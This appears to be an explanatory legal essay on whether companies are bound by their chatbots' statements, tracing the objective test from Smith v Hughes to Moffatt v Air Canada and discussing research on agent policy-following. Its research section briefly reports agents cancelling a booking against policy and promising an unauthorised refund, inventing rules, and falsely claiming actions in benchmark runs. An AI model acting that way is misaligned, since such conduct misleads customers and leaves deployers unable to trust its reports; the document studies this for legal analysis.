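# Is a company contractually bound by what its chatbot tells customers? The objective test from Smith v Hughes to Moffatt v Air Canada

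## How can a company be held to words that no employee wrote?

A customer-service chatbot is a program that answers customers' questions in ordinary language, and some of its answers are wrong. Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot whether a $900 fare is refundable, and the chatbot replies that the airline returns the full price if the customer cancels at least a day before departure. The customer buys the ticket and later cancels in time, but the airline refuses a refund because its fare rules don't allow one on that ticket. No employee wrote the chatbot's answer, and probably none would have approved it.

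The customer may have a complaint in contract, in tort or under consumer law, and the choice affects how much money is at stake.

A customer who sues in contract claims that the answer was a promise and that the airline broke it. Damages follow the expectation measure, which puts the customer where they would be if the airline had kept the promise, and here that means $900. A customer who sues in tort (the law of civil wrongs outside contract) claims that the answer was a careless false statement on which they reasonably relied. This claim is usually called negligent misrepresentation, though English lawyers often say negligent misstatement. Tort damages follow the reliance measure, which puts the customer where they would be if nobody had made the false statement. A customer who would otherwise have bought a refundable ticket elsewhere has lost something by relying on the answer. If the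 customer would have bought the same ticket anyway, the answer caused no loss, so they would recover nothing in tort but still $900 in contract.

Consumer law treats the answer as a misleading commercial practice, even if it contains no promise, and a public regulator can act without waiting for a customer to sue. In Britain the main regulator is the Competition and Markets Authority, whose *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may have to compensate the consumers it misled. The guidance covers consumer protection law and does not settle whether the chatbot's answer became part of a contract.

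That contractual question is harder. Courts in England and Canada generally hold people to what their words and conduct would reasonably convey to the other party, whatever they privately meant. Lawyers call this the objective test and usually trace it to the English case *Smith v Hughes* (1871). In the best-known chatbot case, *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable in tort, so it did not decide whether a chatbot can make a contractual promise.

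### The parts of a contract

An offer is a statement showing willingness to be bound by stated terms as soon as the other party accepts, such as "We will fly you to Toronto on 3 May for $900." Acceptance is agreement to those terms, as when the customer clicks "buy". Consideration is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise, here the customer's $900 and the airline's promise to fly them. English and Canadian courts will not ordinarily enforce a promise without consideration.

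A term is a promise that forms part of the contract, such as "You may cancel for a full refund", and breaking it is a breach. A representation is a statement of fact that leads someone to act but which the speaker does not promise as part of the contract. For example, "This route is rarely full" might persuade a customer to wait a week before booking, but few people would read it as a guarantee of a seat.

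"This fare is refundable" could be a representation, because it describes the airline's existing rules, or a term, because it tells a buyer what the money will purchase. If the customer had already paid when the chatbot mentioned the refund, the airline could also object that the customer gave nothing new in return.

### Who stands behind the chat window

Several businesses may contribute to one chatbot answer. A model developer, such as OpenAI, trains the language model, the program that generates the text. A software supplier, such as the American company Sierra, builds customer-service agents on top of language models and sells them to other businesses. The deployer, in the example the airline, is the company that provides the chatbot to its customers, whoever built the model. The customer bought the ticket from the deployer and normally has no contract with the developer or the supplier.

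One company can fill more than one of these roles. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes a support agent that T-Tech built to answer questions about its referral program. T-Tech further trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models in-house, partly to avoid depending on an outside provider.

### How the chatbot produces an answer

Older chatbots follow a script. Employees draw up a tree of topics, and the program matches the customer's question to a branch and shows a sentence that an employee wrote. The bot can still show the wrong sentence or one that is out of date.

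A language model composes each answer anew. It calculates which word or fragment of a word is likely to follow the text so far, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers. The company deploying the model influences the answer mainly through the text it gives the model along with the customer's question.

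Part of that text is a set of standing instructions, which the customer does not normally see. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a simulation of complaint handling, includes an example. Under these instructions, the agent may offer a refund up to the amount the customer paid, but only for a defective product or a serious failure of service. Where the facts are uncertain, the agent may promise only a later review. The instructions also include the warning "Any promise you make will be treated as a company commitment." Researchers wrote that sentence to make the model careful, and it has no legal force of its own, but it shows that the people who write such instructions foresee that a model will make promises.

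The rest of the text comes from the company's documents and records. A company may have far too much policy material to include with every question, so the software searches for passages that seem relevant and adds them. This is called retrieval. The T-Tech agent starts with its instructions, some rules and an index of 12 policy files. It can search the files, open them and look up the customer's applications. After each result, the model either searches again or chooses an outcome, such as an answer, a clarifying question or a transfer to a human. Before answering, it drafts a reply and checks it against what it found.

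All seven of the T-Tech agent's tools are read-only, so it can tell a customer about a bonus but cannot pay one. Other agents can act. The airline agent in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), also a simulation, can book and cancel reservations, change flights and passengers, and send a certificate. According to the CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), most consumer-facing AI has so far helped people decide and left them to act.

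If a chatbot only gives information, a customer who wants a refund has to pursue the company for it, but if the chatbot has already sent the money, the company has to find a legal ground for getting it back.

### How an answer can state a policy that nobody adopted

The basic procedure of predicting the next word does not check the sentence against the company's actual rules. If the documents do not cover a question, or the search misses the right passage, the model can still produce a fluent answer in the style of a company policy, which engineers call a hallucination. In April 2025, customers of the coding tool Cursor were logged out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to support, and a chatbot called "Sam" replied by email that Cursor allowed one device per subscription as a security feature. eWeek reported that Cursor had no such rule. According to CX Network, some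 customers cancelled their subscriptions before the company corrected the statement.

The Cursor bot invented a restriction, which may mislead customers but gives them no promise to enforce. The contractual problem arises when a chatbot invents a term that favours the customer, as with the $900 refund.

Better search is only part of the remedy. Stoianov and colleagues took 207 conversations in which the answer depended on the policy files and replaced their trained agent's search results with exactly the right passages. The share of answers with a hallucination barely changed, from 8.3% to 8.2%. Another language model judged the answers, counting unsupported claims, distortions of the evidence and breaches of the response rules as hallucinations. For this agent, then, the remaining errors came mostly from how the model used the text, and a deployer could not have removed them just by tidying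 its website.

Human employees can be unreliable too. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims made by T-Tech's human operators and could confirm only 74.8% of them from the files and records available to the AI agent. Many of the rest may have been true, because operators can see customer records that the agent cannot. A model trained to imitate operators may learn to state such facts without being able to check them.

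A chatbot that remembers earlier cases can also make mistakes by treating them as a rule. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of agents that store past interactions, includes a scenario in which an agent remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels. When a customer reports that an accessory was missing from a parcel they had signed for, the agent tells them they have grounds for a full refund, though the returns policy treats signed-for goods differently. Lawyers will recognise this error from human staff, who also turn a few favours into a supposed rule. The researchers constructed the case, so it shows how the error can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

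### How often agents depart from policy

The most widely used test of policy-following is Sierra's *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). It simulates support conversations in which one language model plays the customer and another plays the agent, which has a policy manual and a set of tools. At the end, the software compares the company's database with the state that a correct solution would have left. Later versions are called τ² and τ³.

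OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ranked first on the airline tasks in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* leaderboard on November 20, 2026, with 80.0%, so even the best models there fail about one task in five. GPT-5.1 is considerably older than OpenAI's newest model, and OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, runs the test largely to compare the firms that host the models. Scores are higher in *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of the test with repaired tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.7% on its airline tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 89.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 84.7%.

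The repairs affect how to interpret any of these numbers, because Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were impossible to solve or had no single right answer. In some tasks, the simulated customer had several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the agent passed or failed by luck.

An airline agent in these tests has the whole policy from the start. Real companies often have too much policy for that, so the banking tasks in Sierra's *τ-knowledge* require the agent to search 698 documents, and an average task draws on more than 18 of them. The independent tester Artificial Analysis showed a best score of 51.3% on its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page at the start of December 2026, for the Chinese model Qwen3.8 Max. It has since replaced the banking test in its main index, according to an announcement archived by The Code, so the ranking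 may lack some of the newest models.

The scoring can miss a promise that would matter to a lawyer. OpenRouter describes a run in which a customer asked GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, to cancel a basic economy booking, which the policy did not allow. The agent cancelled it anyway and promised a $208 refund, and it failed because the database had changed. (In another run the same model refused the same request.) But the software checks only the database and, for some tasks, whether certain required figures appear in the agent's messages. This task required none. If the agent had promised the $208 but left the booking alone, it would have passed, even though it would have given the customer the kind of assurance that leads to a lawsuit.

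Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to close that gap by scoring what an agent did separately from what it told the customer about the policy. They re-examined runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks, using GPT-5 as the judge. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that had passed the benchmark contained some violation, which could be a misstated policy, a made-up detail or a false claim to have done something. Those models are now about a year old, and not every violation would matter to a customer. Still, a high benchmark score is weak evidence that an agent describes its company's rules correctly.

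Live results are scarcer, but T-Tech ran a trial over eight days in 2026 that split customers at random between its old scripted bot and its new agent. Professional assessors found at least one error in 25.9% of the scripted bot's conversations that they reviewed and in 9.3% of the new agent's. On this evidence, a company that gives up its script may well mislead fewer people, even though it no longer knows in advance what its chatbot will write. The assessors also reviewed 722 excerpts from the new agent's conversations and found critical errors in 0.7% of them. If that rate held across the 17,745 conversations the agent handled in the trial, about 120 contained a critical error.

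## What does the objective test ask, and through whose eyes?

When a chatbot offers a refund by mistake, the company's objection that it never meant to offer one carries little weight on its own under the objective test. The test comes from *Smith v Hughes*, a dispute about horse feed.

### The farmer and the racehorse trainer

One Saturday in July, a farmer named Smith took a sample of oats to a manager who worked for Hughes, an owner and trainer of racehorses. Smith had forty to fifty quarters to sell and asked 35 shillings a quarter (eight bushels). The manager kept the sample and wrote on Monday that he would take the oats at 34 shillings. Smith then sent sixteen quarters.

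The oats were new, meaning they came from the latest crop. Trainers usually fed their horses old oats, and Hughes told Smith that the new ones were useless to him and that Smith must take them back. Smith refused and sued in the county court at Epsom. He claimed the price of the sixteen quarters (£27 4s.), his loss on reselling another twenty-nine, and the cost of five weeks' storage.

The law report, reprinted in Finch's *A Selection of Cases on the English Law of Contract* (1886), records the witnesses' evidence. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the word "old" had been used. The manager said he had told Smith that he was always a buyer of good old oats, and that Smith had answered that he had some. Smith swore that neither of them had mentioned the age of the oats. Under cross-examination the manager hesitated and contradicted himself somewhat on the point. Hughes also called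 evidence that no prudent buyer would pay 34 shillings for new oats, which suggested that Smith must have realised the buyer thought he was getting old ones. But oats were very scarce, and Smith said that another trainer had since offered him money for new ones.

The county court judge told the jury to find for Hughes if either he or Smith had used the word "old" in making the contract. If neither had, they should still find for Hughes if Smith believed that Hughes believed, or was under the impression, that he was contracting for old oats. The jury found for Hughes without saying on which ground. The judge had told them he was inclined to think nobody said "old", so the verdict may well have rested on the second ground. Smith appealed, arguing that a seller has no duty to correct a mistake he did nothing to cause.

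### Why the judges ordered a new trial

Three judges of the Queen's Bench heard the appeal and gave judgment on 6 June 1871. They all wanted a new trial, though for different reasons.

Chief Justice Cockburn thought the question about Smith's belief was wrong in law. The manager had kept the sample for at least a day and could have found out that the oats were new. Hughes received oats that matched the sample, and Smith had said nothing to mislead him. Cockburn also distinguished the terms of a contract from a party's motive for making it. Both sides had agreed on the sale of this parcel of oats. Hughes bought them because he believed they were old, but he had not made their age a condition. Cockburn compared him with a man who buys a horse without a warranty because he thinks it is sound. The contract stands even if the horse turns out to be unsound and the seller could have guessed the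 buyer's assumption from the price.

Blackburn and Hannen agreed that Hughes could not escape the contract merely because he mistakenly believed the oats were old. But if he believed that the seller was *promising* old oats, he was mistaken about the terms of the deal. In that case the two men had not agreed to the same thing, and there might be no contract to enforce.

Hannen thought the judge had meant to ask about this second sort of mistake, and that the question was correct if read that way. If Smith knew that Hughes took him to be promising old oats, he could not hold Hughes to a bargain for new ones. But a jury could easily have taken the question to mean only "Did Smith know that Hughes thought the oats were old?" Blackburn had the same worry. He also saw little evidence that Hughes had believed Smith was promising old oats, if nobody had used the word "old".

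The court sent the case back without deciding that Smith should be paid, because the jury might have confused a belief about the oats with a belief about the contract's terms. Similarly, a customer who wrongly assumes that a fare is refundable is in Hughes's position as Cockburn saw it, but one who asks the chatbot and is told "yes" has a much better argument that refundability was a term of the contract.

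ICLR's *Smith v Hughes*, the law reporters' index entry for the decision, summarises it as a ruling on sellers who stay silent while buyers deceive themselves. The case is famous for the objective test, which comes from a few supporting lines in which Blackburn explained when a person who did not mean to agree is still bound. Hannen similarly said that a party may, by his own fault, lose the right to say that he understood the deal differently from the other side. His example was a seller who shows the wrong sample by mistake and is still held to the sale.

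### Blackburn's test, element by element

Blackburn started from what the parties actually intended. If they intended different terms, he said, there is no contract unless the circumstances prevent one of them from denying that he agreed. His objective test describes those circumstances. It applies "whatever a man's real intention may be" and has four elements.

The person must have done something. Blackburn wrote of how a man "conducts himself", which covers words, a nod or a delivery of goods. An email left in the drafts folder does not count, however clearly it shows what the writer was thinking.

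Under the objective test, a party's conduct must lead a reasonable person to believe that he was assenting to the other party's terms. Seeming friendly or interested is not enough, and neither is appearing to agree to different terms.

The other party must actually have held that belief. Blackburn wrote of the other party entering into the contract "upon that belief", so it is not enough that a reasonable person would have held it.

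Finally, the other party must have contracted because of it. A customer who reads about the refund and then buys the ticket meets this requirement, but one who reads about it a week after paying does not, at least for that purchase. Blackburn did not require any loss beyond entering into the contract.

If all four elements are present, the person is bound as if he had intended to agree. He cannot get out of the contract by proving that he meant something else.

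Blackburn cited an 1848 decision, *Freeman And Another, Assignees of William Broadbent v Cooke*, as his source. That case concerned estoppel, a rule that stops people from denying in court something they led another person to believe and act on. The last two elements are there because people can complain of an appearance only if they believed it and acted on it.

Blackburn's wording covers someone who seems to *accept* the other side's terms. In a chatbot case, the company more often seems to *offer* something, which the customer then accepts. English courts apply the same reasoning to both. In *The Leonidas D* (1985), Robert Goff explained in the Court of Appeal that a person whose conduct looks like an offer is bound, even if they didn't intend one, if the other side accepts it believing that it represents what the person actually intends.

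### The other party must really have believed it

Under Blackburn's version of the test, a statement can look exactly like a promise and still not bind the company, because the particular customer did not take it for one. Lawyers often shorten the test to "what would a reasonable observer think?", which makes it sound wider than it is because it leaves out what the customer actually believed.

Imagine three people who each receive the chatbot's answer that the $900 fare is refundable. One believes it and buys the ticket. Another buys without reading the answer and finds it later in the chat history. The last has read the fare rules, thinks the chatbot is talking nonsense, and buys the ticket anyway while saving a screenshot for a future lawsuit. A reasonable observer who saw only the transcripts would read all of them in the same way. On Blackburn's test only the person who believed the answer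 can rely on it. (The person with the screenshot has the further difficulty, which Hannen identified, that nobody may snap up a promise they know the other side did not mean.)

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this requirement in *The Hannah Blumenthal*, reported in 1983. The buyers of a second-hand ship had complained of defects and started an arbitration, which then drifted for years. When the buyers tried to arrange a hearing, the sellers argued that both sides had agreed, by their long silence, to abandon the arbitration. The sellers lost, even though silence of that length might well suggest to an outsider that everyone had given up. They had gone on trying to trace witnesses, which showed that they had not themselves taken the buyers' silence to mean the dispute was over. Lord Diplock said that the parties' intentions, as each was communicated to *and understood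 by* the other, must coincide.

*The Hannah Blumenthal* is the clearest authority for treating actual belief as a separate element, but the case was unusual because the sellers' own files contradicted them. Most claimants will find belief easier to prove. If a customer asks about refunds, gets a clear answer and buys within a few minutes, a court can infer that the customer believed the answer unless something in the conversation suggests otherwise. A chat transcript is unusually good evidence of what the customer believed, because it may show that they checked the point carefully before paying or that they tried a dozen phrasings until the program gave the answer they wanted.

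### Whose reasonable reading counts?

A reasonable person has to judge the promise from someone's position. The promisor is the party whose promise is in dispute, here the airline, and the promisee is the party who received it, here the customer.

Suppose the chatbot writes, "Cancel in time and you'll get the full value of your ticket back." Inside the airline, "full value" means a travel voucher, so a reasonable person in the airline's position would read the sentence as offering a voucher. A reasonable customer would expect $900 in money, and a stranger who read the transcript probably would too. Now suppose the airline had emailed this customer a week earlier to explain that "full value" always means a voucher. A reasonable person in the customer's position has seen the email and would expect a voucher, while the stranger, who knows only the transcript, would still expect money.

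In a 1984 article, *The Meaning of Objectivity in Contract*, William Howarth gave these viewpoints their usual names: promisor objectivity, promisee objectivity and detached objectivity. J. P. Vorster disputed this classification in the same journal in 1987, according to *Law of Contract* (2012), a set of student notes. The classification is still a convenient way to sort the cases, because English judges have at times used language that fits each viewpoint.

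Lord Denning came closest to the stranger's view. In *Solle v Butcher* (1950) he treated a contract as made once the parties had, to all outward appearances, agreed on the same terms, whatever was in their minds. In *Rose v Pim* (1953), the outward agreement prevailed over what both parties had hoped to achieve. A London firm had an order for feveroles, a kind of bean. It asked its supplier what they were, and the supplier wrongly answered that they were just horsebeans. The two firms then made a contract for horsebeans, both thinking that this would get them feveroles. The Court of Appeal refused to correct the written contract because the firms had outwardly agreed only on horsebeans.

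J. R. Spencer attacked Denning's approach in 1973 as the theory of the "fly on the wall". *Great Debates in Contract Law* explains that Spencer read Blackburn as giving words and conduct the meaning that a reasonable person in the other party's position would give them. This reading fits *Smith v Hughes* better. Blackburn's test is meant to protect someone who relied on an appearance, so what matters is how things appeared to that person, not to an observer who relied on nothing.

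The case for the promisor's viewpoint is weaker as a general rule, but that viewpoint can explain cases in which the promisee caused the confusion. In *Scriven v Hindley* (1913) an auctioneer was selling hemp and tow, a much cheaper fibre, in lots that carried the same shipping mark. The catalogue did not make clear which lots were hemp and which were tow. A buyer who thought he was bidding for hemp offered an extravagant price for the tow, and the court held that there was no contract. The bid was plainly for the lot on sale from the auctioneer's viewpoint, but a reasonable bidder could have made the same mistake, and the sellers could not profit from confusion that their own side had created.

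The choice of viewpoint would make a large difference in chatbot cases. A reasonable company knows that its language model sometimes invents policies. If courts read the chatbot's answer from the company's side, they might treat every surprising promise as a probable error, and the customer would bear the risk of a defect that only the company could know about. If they read it from the customer's side, the answer means what it would mean to someone who sees a chat window on an airline's website and knows no more than most customers about how it works. A detached observer's reading could favour either side, depending on how much the court assumes the observer knows about language models. The promisee's viewpoint is the best starting point, both for this reason and because it fits Blackburn's words.

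Even so, Blackburn's test combines an objective standard with a subjective one. The reading must be reasonable, and the other party must have held it. Mindy Chen-Wishart, one of the critics of this combination, called *Smith v Hughes* an "oxymoron" in the title of a 2009 essay. A supporter of a single objective standard can reply that a party's knowledge is just one of the circumstances in which a reasonable person would read the words. On that view, the customer who has read the fare rules loses because a reasonable person with that knowledge would not have taken the chatbot's answer as a promise.

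That argument explains why the customer with the screenshot loses, but not why the customer who never read the answer does, since a reasonable person who read it would have believed it. Explaining the second result requires either the belief requirement or the ordinary rule that nobody can accept an offer they do not know about. In *Reconciling contract law's objective and subjective standards* (2023), Sage describes some scholars as defending objectivity alone and others as looking for one abstract rationale behind both standards. He instead tries to work out what each standard is meant to achieve. The disagreement makes no practical difference in most disputes with a company, because an honest customer who has read the answer satisfies either version of the test.

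### The test in the highest courts today

Modern judges usually state the test without Blackburn's detail. The leading English statement comes from the UK Supreme Court's *RTS Flexible Systems Limited v Molkerei Alois Müller Gmbh & Company KG* (2010). The dispute was about packing machinery that RTS was to build and install for a dairy company at a price of £1,682,000. The parties began under a letter of intent, a provisional contract meant to last only until they signed a full one. The letter expired on 27 May 2005 with the full contract still unsigned, but RTS carried on working.

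Each court reached a different answer. The trial judge found a contract to do the work at the agreed price, but without the detailed conditions the parties had been negotiating. The Court of Appeal found no contract at all after the letter expired. The Supreme Court found a contract that included the detailed conditions, as the parties had amended them. Under one of those conditions, the contract would not take effect until both sides had signed and exchanged copies. According to The In-House Lawyer's *Supreme Court warns*, Lord Clarke thought the only reasonable inference was that the parties had in effect agreed to waive that condition.

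UKSC Blog's *Case Comment RTS Flexible Systems Limited v Molkerei Alois Muller GmbH* quotes Lord Clarke as saying that the general principles "are not in doubt". The parties' subjective state of mind does not matter. A court considers whether "what was communicated between them by words or conduct" shows objectively that they intended to create legal relations and had agreed on every term which they or the law regarded as essential. Some economically important terms can remain open if the parties' dealings, viewed objectively, show that they intended to be bound before agreeing on those terms.

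Lord Clarke began with appearances, whereas Blackburn had begun with real intentions and brought in appearances as an exception. Lord Clarke's summary also leaves out the other party's actual belief, but this is weak support for the argument, which a company's opponent might make, that belief no longer matters. Nobody in *RTS* claimed to have disbelieved what the other side conveyed, so the court had no reason to discuss the point, and *The Hannah Blumenthal* remains good authority on it. The phrase "communicated between them" also fits the parties' own viewpoint more naturally than a stranger's.

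The Canadian equivalent comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Ethiopian Orthodox Tewahedo Church v. Aga* (2021). Five members of a Toronto congregation had served on a committee that investigated a movement some people considered heretical. The archbishop did not accept the committee's findings, and after a dispute the church expelled the five. They sued, claiming the church had ignored its own procedures. A court could help them only if they had a legal right to those procedures, and the only plausible source of that right was a contract with the church.

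Ontario's Court of Appeal thought there was evidence of a contract. The members had applied to join, filled in forms and offered monthly payments, and the church had a written constitution and bylaws. The Supreme Court disagreed because nothing showed an objective intention to enter into *legal* relations. The sample application form had a line for a monthly contribution, but its English text did not mention the constitution or the bylaws. Justice Rowe asked whether the parties' conduct would lead a reasonable person to conclude that they intended to be bound, and he allowed courts to consider the surrounding circumstances as well as the documents.

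Bhabha, in *What Makes a Contract?*, suggested that the decision may be "deceptively significant", since the court seemed to insist on a condition that judges often don't mention. In a chatbot case, this condition adds to Blackburn's second element, because a reasonable person must see an agreement with legal consequences. The condition was a serious obstacle for members of a church, but it is much easier for someone buying a ticket to meet, because courts ordinarily presume that people who do business with each other intend their bargains to be binding.

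### A thumbs-up for 87 tonnes of flax

A Saskatchewan case shows how courts apply these principles to an informal digital message. On 26 March 2021, after some telephone calls, Kent Mickleborough, a grain buyer at South West Terminal, drew up and signed a contract for 87 tonnes of flax. He sent a photo of it to the farmer Chris Achter with the words "Please confirm flax contract", according to CTV News' *Appeal dismissed in Sask. 'thumbs up' emoji case*. Achter replied with only a thumbs-up emoji and never delivered the flax.

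Achter maintained that his thumbs-up only confirmed that the message had arrived, and that he expected to see the full terms later. A thumbs-up can mean that, so a judge looking for his private intention would have had to decide whether to believe him. Under the objective test, the judge could instead consider what the emoji would have conveyed to a reasonable person who knew how the two men did business. They had made earlier grain contracts by text message. Mickleborough would send a picture of the contract, and Achter would reply with something like "ok" or "looks good" and later deliver the grain. Against that background, the emoji looked like another acceptance.

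The trial judge, Timothy Keene, found that there was a contract. The price of flax had meanwhile risen from about C$17 a bushel to C$41, and Goldman's *Thumbs-Up Emoji Formed Binding Sales Contract in Canada* reports an award of about C$82,000. The award followed the expectation measure, and it exceeded the roughly C$58,000 that Achter would have earned from the sale.

On appeal, according to Fillmore Riley's *Two thumbs up*, he argued that there was no agreement and, separately, that any agreement was unenforceable under section 6(1) of Saskatchewan's *Sale of Goods Act*, which requires a signed note for many sales of goods. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled against him by two to one. McCarthy Tétrault's *Is an Emoji a Signature?* (2024) reports that the judges divided over the signature. The majority accepted the text message with the emoji as a valid signature on these particular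 facts, and the dissenting judge did not. The dissent therefore matters mainly for statutes that require a signature, and it does little to weaken the ruling on agreement. On 24 July 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal, according to its docket for *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd* (2025). Such a refusal leaves the decision standing without endorsing its reasoning.

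Lawson Lundell's *Next Generation Contract Formation* states the question in such cases as what "a reasonable observer, knowledgeable of the relevant circumstances", would conclude. This resembles the fly-on-the-wall version of the test. An observer who knows the whole history between Achter and Mickleborough knows about as much as a reasonable person in Mickleborough's position, so the two versions would normally give the same answer. They differ only when the promisee knew something the observer did not, or did not believe what the observer would have believed. Neither was the problem here, since Mickleborough evidently thought he had bought some flax.

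The decision is good authority that an informal message on a screen can bind its sender to a meaning the sender did not intend. It is weaker support for a customer with no previous dealings with the company, who has no earlier messages to explain the latest one. The case also differs from the airline's because Achter chose his emoji himself, whereas nobody at the airline chose the chatbot's sentence.

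### The elements in a chatbot case

Applied to a company and its customer, Blackburn's test, with the modern requirement of legal intention added, has these elements:

1. The company communicated something to the customer, by words or conduct.
2. A reasonable person in the customer's position, knowing what the customer knew, would have understood it as agreement to be legally bound on particular terms.
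3. The customer did understand it that way.
4. The customer entered into the contract on that understanding.

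## What did Moffatt v Air Canada decide?

Nobody applied those elements in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In its reasons, British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, addressed only whether the airline had negligently misrepresented how to claim a bereavement fare. It found that the airline had, and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages.

### The chatbot's answer and the linked page

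Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Air Canada sells reduced fares to people who travel because a close relative has died, and Moffatt asked the site's support chatbot about these fares. It answered that a passenger who needed to travel immediately, or had "already travelled", could claim the reduced rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

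The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer were a link to a page titled "Bereavement travel". Under the policy on that page, passengers could not ask for the reduced fare after they had travelled. Air Canada's *Bereavement travel* still contains this exclusion. The tribunal made no finding on whether Moffatt had opened the link.

Moffatt also phoned the airline that day to ask how large the discount was. By their account, an employee said each flight would cost about $380. No evidence showed that the employee said whether Moffatt could apply afterwards. Moffatt bought a one-way ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, on 16 November, another one back for $845.38. They first asked for the discount on 17 November, the day before the return flight. Because they had not finished travelling, the request may have been in time even under the policy on the linked page, at least for the ticket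 back, but the tribunal did not explore this.

The two sides exchanged emails until February 2023. Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, and pointed out the link. Air Canada still refused the refund, and Moffatt claimed $880.

### How the tribunal found negligence

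Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation because Moffatt said they had relied on the chatbot. Rivers took the requirements from the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Queen v. Cognos* (1993). Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

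Rivers held in a single sentence that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because the airline was a service provider and Moffatt was its customer. Rivers wrote little about whether the chatbot's answer was misleading, which the airline had conceded in its email.

On negligence, Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. These points support Rivers's finding that Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable, but they don't show what the airline did wrong when it built or maintained the chatbot. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman criticised the decision for this gap. Air Canada could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer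 was wrong but not careless. A better-prepared company might win on that argument in tort, but it would not help in contract, where a company that breaks a promise is ordinarily liable however careful it was.

Finally, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay the full fare. This showed that the chatbot's answer had influenced Moffatt, but it makes the damages harder to explain.

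### Who called the chatbot a separate legal entity?

In the best-known passage of the decision, Rivers wrote that Air Canada denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but did not explain why. Rivers said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers called this a remarkable submission and rejected it. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

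The phrase "separate legal entity" is therefore Rivers's description of what the argument amounted to. Press accounts often present it as the airline's own position. Information Age's *Businesses liable for AI chatbot mistakes*, for example, put "responsible for its own actions" in quotation marks as something the airline tried to argue.

Air Canada may have meant only that a chatbot, like an employee, could not change the fare rules. An airline's tariff is the published document that contains its fares and conditions. Under Rule 5(J) of Air Canada's *Domestic Tariff* (2024), no "agent, servant or representative" has authority to change or waive its terms. The airline last revised that rule in 2020, so it was in force when Moffatt booked. The wording is close enough to the argument in Rivers's account to suggest that Air Canada was paraphrasing its tariff. This is a guess, but it would explain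 why a large airline seemed to be arguing that its website contained an independent legal person.

Private-law scholars discussed the argument on the Obligations Discussion Group email list in February 2024. Barry Allan of the University of Otago wondered whether the airline had taken it from defamation cases in which courts did not hold Google responsible for automated search results. Daly (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, replied that an employee, possibly without legal training, had represented the airline, and that the tribunal generally does not let lawyers represent the parties.

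Others on the list thought Rivers was right to reject the argument. Low (2024) wrote that businesses may use whatever technology they like to make representations, "deterministic or stochastic" (without or with an element of chance), but should expect to be liable if the representations are false. The barrister Matthew Hoyle saw no difference between a chatbot that gives wrong answers and a help page that shows wrong information because of a software error. Hoyle added that even if the chatbot were a separate person, the airline had given it apparent authority to answer customers by putting it on the website. A speaker has apparent authority to bind a company when the company has made it look as if the speaker has that power.

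### What the tribunal did not decide

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided Moffatt, hears small claims of up to $5,000 (McKeen, 2024, *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*). It is not a court, although GZERO Media's *Keeping your promises* reported that a Canadian court had made Air Canada honour its AI chatbot's promises. Moffatt could enforce the tribunal's order through a court, but the tribunal's reasoning does not bind any court in later cases.

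The tribunal also did not enforce a promise. Rivers did not consider whether the chatbot had made an offer, what a reasonable customer would have understood from its answer, or whether that answer had become a term of the contract.

The description of the chatbot as AI is doubtful too. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* quotes an airline spokesperson as saying that the company developed it before generative AI became available. If so, the chatbot was probably showing a sentence that somebody at the airline had written or approved, so the case is more like one about an out-of-date web page than one about a hallucination. Sookman added a note that in that case the ruling would only affirm long-standing law on programmed computers. Rivers's reasoning does not depend on the technology, so a later tribunal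 could easily extend it to a language model, but that tribunal would have to consider whether customers can reasonably rely on a program that they know makes things up.

Contract came up once, when Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff as a defence. The airline did not give the tribunal a copy of those terms. Rivers said that a "sophisticated litigant" should know better than to assert what a contract contains without producing it, and held that Air Canada had not proved a contractual defence.

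In *Davis v. Air Canada* (2025), the Civil Resolution Tribunal heard a claim about a passenger with an expired residency card. Air Canada staff in London had let the passenger board the first leg of a journey, but Lufthansa staff in Frankfurt refused to let the passenger board the second. This time Air Canada filed the ticket's conditions of carriage, and the tribunal dismissed the claim for $4,293.85. *Davis* did not involve a misleading chatbot, but the result suggests that the missing document in *Moffatt* could have mattered.

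### The damages

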